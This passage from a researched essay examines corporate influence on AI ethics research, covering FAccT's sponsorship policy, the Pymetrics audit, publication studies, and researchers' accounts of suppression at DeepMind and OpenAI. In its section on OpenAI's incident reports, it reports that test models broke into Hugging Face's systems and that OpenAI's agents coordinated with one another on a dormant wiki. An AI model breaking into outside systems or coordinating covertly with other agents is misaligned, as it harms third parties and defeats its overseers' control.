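If only a bare quorum voted, the 18 members with company ties would be one vote short of saving a sponsor on their own. There is no reason to expect them to vote together, since a Microsoft employee gains nothing obvious from Google's sponsorship. The committee rejected Google and Meta in 2022. The better argument for stricter rules is that outsiders cannot check whether employment affected anyone's vote.

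### Recommendations and current policy

Barocas and Hildebrandt made 22 recommendations, which were awaiting the Steering Committee's approval in August 2023. They decided against detailed criteria for acceptable sponsors. They argued that such criteria would exclude some organisations by mistake and miss others, and that a sponsor that met them could present this as an endorsement. They wanted the organisers to use their judgement, and they wanted FAccT to state that accepting money does not imply approval.

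That position is awkward because they also write that rejecting a sponsor signals that FAccT finds the sponsor's behaviour illegitimate. If rejection signals that, a company that survives a contested vote can reasonably claim to have passed a test.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Sponsorship policy now in force |
|---|---|
| Disclaim endorsement of sponsors | Yes |
| Hold a vote if two members object | Yes |
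| Publish the budget online, with each sponsor's contribution | Projected budget at the conference's town hall, final details on its Slack workspace |
| Let no sponsor supply more than 20% of sponsorship income | No cap |
| Set quotas for money from industry, government, foundations and universities | No quotas |
| Bar members from voting if they have a job, funding or family tie involving the sponsor or a direct competitor | No such rule |

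The two recommendations that FAccT follows most closely, the disclaimer and the two-objection rule, required little change. Both already appear in its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for the 2023 conference, which took place a month before the review. The missing measures would have restricted sponsors or voters. Even the 20% cap was modest, since the four largest sponsors of 2022 had each exceeded it by only half a percentage point.

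FAccT's policy on sponsors' events has become less strict. In 2023 sponsors could not organise parties or other events alongside the conference. FAccT now says it is reviewing its policy on such events and does not support events for recruitment or brand promotion, but it does not rule out other kinds.

The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs a leading conference on language technology, adapted its sponsorship policy directly from FAccT's.

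### The companies return

In 2022 FAccT treated money from Google and DeepMind differently, but the distinction largely disappeared when Alphabet, which owns both, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the lab where Gebru had worked, in 2023. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists Google DeepMind as a supporter of the conference, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. The only other supporters listed are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and a body called Trustworthy Data Science & Security.

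Meta returned as a sponsor three years after the committee had rejected it. Under FAccT's rules, either fewer than two members objected or the objectors failed to win the vote. ACM did not publish the sponsorship amounts, so the companies' share cannot be compared with their 71% in 2022.

FAccT's members remain divided over corporate funding. At the 2025 town hall, a speaker who raised concerns about it received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long, who were in the room, then found more divided opinions in an online poll, which they describe in *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026). They used Polis, which lets people vote on short statements and add their own. Between 26 June and 1 August 2025, 128 people took part. Twelve joined on the first day, when the researchers ran a session at the conference, and most of the others joined later through messages on FAccT's email list and Slack.

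Thirty-four percent of participants agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, and 43% disagreed. A compromise, to take only as much industry money as the conference needs to operate, was supported by 38% and opposed by 28%. But 72% opposed ending financial support for attendees as a way to reduce reliance on sponsors, and only 3% favoured it.

The participants were self-selected, made up about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, and could have voted twice from different devices. Even in a random sample of that size, the nine-point gap over corporate sponsors could easily be due to chance. The result shows that the ovation did not reflect everyone's view, but it does not establish a majority for either side.

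Dudy and colleagues also report that 72% wanted FAccT to scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers and narratives. That figure deserves less weight because no more than 50 people voted on the statement. The statement also called for including more people and topics from outside the US and Europe, so some voters may have agreed with only that part.

Refusing a company's money has not ruled out working with its researchers at FAccT. Stark and Michael Madaio of Google were two of the four programme chairs for the 2026 conference in Montréal. FAccT also lists eight Google employees among about 125 area chairs. Two of them, Mark Diaz and Ben Hutchinson, had been named as authors on the draft of "Stochastic Parrots" but not on the published paper. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, was also an area chair.

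## Can a company's own lab do research critical of the company?

Luke Stark could turn down Google's money and keep his job, but researchers employed by a company would generally have to quit to do the same. People who know the problem well disagree about whether such researchers can do serious work against their employer's interests. Some think they can't, while others reply that only insiders have the data to find out what AI products do to people. Gebru's former team at Google held that the research is possible if the company guarantees its freedom.

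### The case against

Meredith Whittaker helped organise a staff walkout at Google in 2018 and left the following year. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) credits the celebrated advances in AI mainly to data and computing power held by a few large companies, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Researchers need those resources to work on this kind of AI, so the companies gain influence over universities and the direction of AI. Whittaker compares this influence to the US military's past hold over science and concludes that it leaves critical researchers, inside and outside academia, in "a treacherous position".

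Whittaker's argument applies to universities almost as much as to company labs, so it gives a researcher little reason to prefer one to the other. Much critical research also needs little computing power. "Stochastic Parrots" was a survey of existing work, and the team that recovered training data from GPT-2 attacked a model that anyone could download. Her argument is stronger for questions about how people use a product, which nobody can study properly without the company's records.

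*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines a case in which a company did give academics inside access. Pymetrics sold software that gave job applicants short tests and scored them by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. It paid a team at Northeastern University to audit the software and showed them source code it normally kept secret. The team agreed to test only criteria the company had specified. The main one was the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, under which each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. For example, if half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the women must pass.

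The software met the standard, and FAccT published the audit in 2021. Four of its eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including the chief executive, who was listed last, a position that often goes to the senior author. Wilson, the lead academic, sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues object mostly to the question the audit answered. The four-fifths rule compares pass rates but does not cover whether the tests measure anything relevant to the job, and the auditors did not challenge it as a definition of fairness. Young and colleagues also think it unlikely that Wilson's team would have submitted a paper contradicting the company's claims. They offer no direct evidence for this. Wilson's team disclosed the funding and the restrictions, and stated that Pymetrics had not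 altered the methods or results. The best defence of the arrangement is that outsiders could not have examined the code without the company's consent. But a customer reading "independently audited" would not learn that Pymetrics had chosen the question.

Staff at a company lab can face the same limit without any contract. One anonymous respondent to the survey in *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Only 60 of the 918 people invited replied, so the survey cannot show how common that view is.

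In December 2021, a year after her exit from Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research independently of the companies, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Alex Hanna, who had sent the Ethical AI team's letter to Pichai, later joined her. DAIR's researchers can publish without a company's permission, but they lack inside access to companies' products.

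Leaving a company also does not end a researcher's dependence on technology money, which reaches universities and foundations too, as the Grey Hoodie Project and FAccT's sponsorship review pointed out. Young and colleagues concede that many academics have to negotiate funding "as a matter of institutional survival". The dependence is weaker outside a company, however. A foundation can decline to renew a grant, but it does not usually have lawyers review the draft, and it cannot dismiss a professor.

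### The case for

Defenders of company labs can argue that staff see evidence outsiders can't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is critical of the labs, but it lists what only the companies hold: records of users' conversations, reports of safety failures, the data used to adjust models, and the results of internal tests.

Insiders can also change a product before the public gets it. Carlini, who had complained about lawyers' edits at Google in 2021, gave this as his main reason for staying in industry when he left Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he had considered founding a security non-profit and, briefly, applying for university posts, but chose a year at Anthropic because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. Researchers with scarce skills may also have some power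 over their employers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside OpenAI and Anthropic that was reshaping both companies. Junior staff have much less of this power. Carlini acknowledged that Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get.

Labs do publish unflattering work. Anthropic has reported that people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. But a company can report such misuse without questioning its own business. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies' occasional disclosures of risk deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore similar harm from ordinary, profitable use.

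### The Ethical AI team's condition

In a December 2020 letter, the remaining members of Gebru's team argued that a company lab could do critical research under certain conditions. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) report in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted to be free to contest Google's "immediate revenue agendas" and to investigate AI deployed by its competitors. The team asked for a public commitment to academic integrity, apologies to Gebru from Dean and Kacholia, and an offer for her to return in a higher position.

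The team wrote of the company's "short-term" interests, which implies that Google would benefit in the long run from learning about its products' faults early. That may well be true, but the managers who deal with the immediate harm to the business are often not the ones who would benefit later. Google could also abandon a voluntary commitment as soon as keeping it hurt the business. When staff had pressed for changes in the 2018 walkout, the company made some but left most of the organisers' demands unmet.

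### What company labs publish

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das et al., 2024) estimates how much companies publish on the ethical and social effects of AI. The researchers collected peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 companies with at least one US patent in AI, and trained software to pick out the relevant ones. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, about 179 (34.5%) had at least one paper on these effects. Among the 100 companies and 100 universities with the most AI papers, the companies devoted a smaller share of their output to the subject. A keyword search and a language model produced the same pattern.

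Google, IBM and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates close to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at three responsible AI conferences had a company author, and Google researchers contributed to ten. Google was one of the field's most productive employers in the same period that it edited papers and dismissed Gebru, so a large output does not rule out interference.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies wrote less often than academics about moral questions and environmental concerns, and that company patents rarely cited responsible AI research. The patent result is only weak evidence against the claim that insiders change products, because an improvement such as Model Cards would probably never appear in a patent.

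Strauss and colleagues studied more recent work on generative AI. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%, but their work in this area concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release.

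They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers matched. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | Academic papers | Company papers | Academic, per 1,000 | Company, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
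| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |

Companies published far less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, about as much on persuasion and audits, and, relative to their output, twice as much on models' false statements. That last subject is unflattering to companies, so the pattern does not look like a simple policy of avoiding embarrassment. Universities also have medical schools, which may explain part of the gap in medicine. However, the search identified papers by subject and not by conclusion, so a paper claiming to fix false statements counted the same as one exposing them.

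Strauss and colleagues' funders included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, so money made in technology can evidently fund criticism of technology companies, at least when it passes through a foundation.

Neither study can measure suppression, because very different amounts of it could produce the same published record. Strauss and colleagues attribute 1,527 papers to companies, 67 of them on the high-risk subjects. If company researchers had written about those subjects as often as academics did, and their employers had blocked only papers of this kind, the researchers would have written roughly 94 such papers, and 27 would be missing. If the researchers were just less interested in the subjects, none would be missing. Papers that reviewers softened count as published, and abandoned projects do not appear in the record. Evidence of suppression therefore has to come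 from drafts, internal messages and people willing to talk.

### Testimony since 2024

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

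Delaying a paper about a new technique is ordinary commercial secrecy and does little harm to critical research. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Ethical AI team had asked in 2020 for the freedom to do both kinds of research, and if the scientists' account is right, Google's lab did not meet that condition.

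Carlini had announced his departure a month earlier. He wrote that getting approval for papers had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined in 2018, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his immediate managers. Four years after complaining about lawyers' edits, he was still arguing that scientists should write without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He kept the details of his internal complaints private, so outsiders cannot check them and DeepMind had little specific to answer. But he had published a great deal at Google, so he had no need to make excuses for his career there.

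At OpenAI the dispute was about economic research. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, left in October 2024. He complained that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and reassigned its economic researchers. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

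Four people told Wired that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm, such as the jobs it might replace. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous analysis. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes both sides. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

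These replies do not settle whether OpenAI withheld particular findings, but the reporting line is more telling than the anonymous accounts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. An executive responsible for protecting the company's reputation is badly placed to decide whether its economists should publish findings that could damage it.

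The closest recent parallel to Gebru's case came in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had gone "outside established company procedures" (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). The three said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs and accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*). They also warned that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI denied retaliating (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026).

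Outsiders cannot judge the case without seeing the documents, as with Mitchell's dismissal from Google. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and the rule may also keep safety evidence from people who should have it. OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers.

According to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what external evaluators of their models could publish, citing trade secrets. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration with legally binding confidentiality rules among DeepMind's London staff, who wanted to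 discuss the risks of AI in public.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has also published a good deal that embarrasses it. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In September, according to Riley, it introduced a framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with reports on six new incidents. Riley also notes that outside researchers found OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinating with one another on a dormant German wiki.

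These reports are evidence that companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. But they concern safety incidents, at least one of which had a victim that could have gone public itself. They are weak evidence that OpenAI would publish a study finding that its products destroy jobs or make users dependent. OpenAI also dismissed the three safety researchers about two weeks after introducing its framework. A company can be fairly open about what its models did while tightly controlling which employees may discuss it and with whom.

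### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Freedom it protects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written review rules, with reasons, deadlines and an outside appeal | Publishing | Google's 2021 measures did not include an outside appeal |
| Disclosure of funding and of the company's role | None directly, but readers can judge the work | FAccT expanded its funding disclosures in 2022 |
| Whistleblower law | Keeping a job | In effect in California since January 2026, for severe risks |
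| Outside access to company data | Choosing a question | Largely voluntary, on the companies' terms |
| Public funding | Choosing a question and keeping funding | Available, but scarce |

Review rules would help most if companies also had to keep a record of the papers they blocked. Medicine has similar records in its clinical trial registers, which show that a study began even if its results never appear. Young and colleagues propose a registry of research funding for all of computing, which would reveal financial ties but not blocked papers.

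California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harms described in a paper like Gebru's, on the environmental impact and biases of language models, would fall well below these thresholds. The law also doesn't give anyone a right to publish, and its list of recipients doesn't include independent safety groups like the one in the OpenAI case.

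Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders several levels of access to data on how people use AI products. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers who took part in good faith would be protected from lawsuits. The plan would let outsiders study questions that only staff can answer now. The auditors' confidentiality agreements are its weak point, because Young and colleagues identify such agreements as a cause of gaps in the published record. The plan would need to guarantee auditors the right to publish their conclusions.

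Public money would reduce the dependence Whittaker describes only if it also paid for computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot programme begun in 2024, gives academics access to computers and models, but companies including Microsoft and Nvidia contribute some of these resources.
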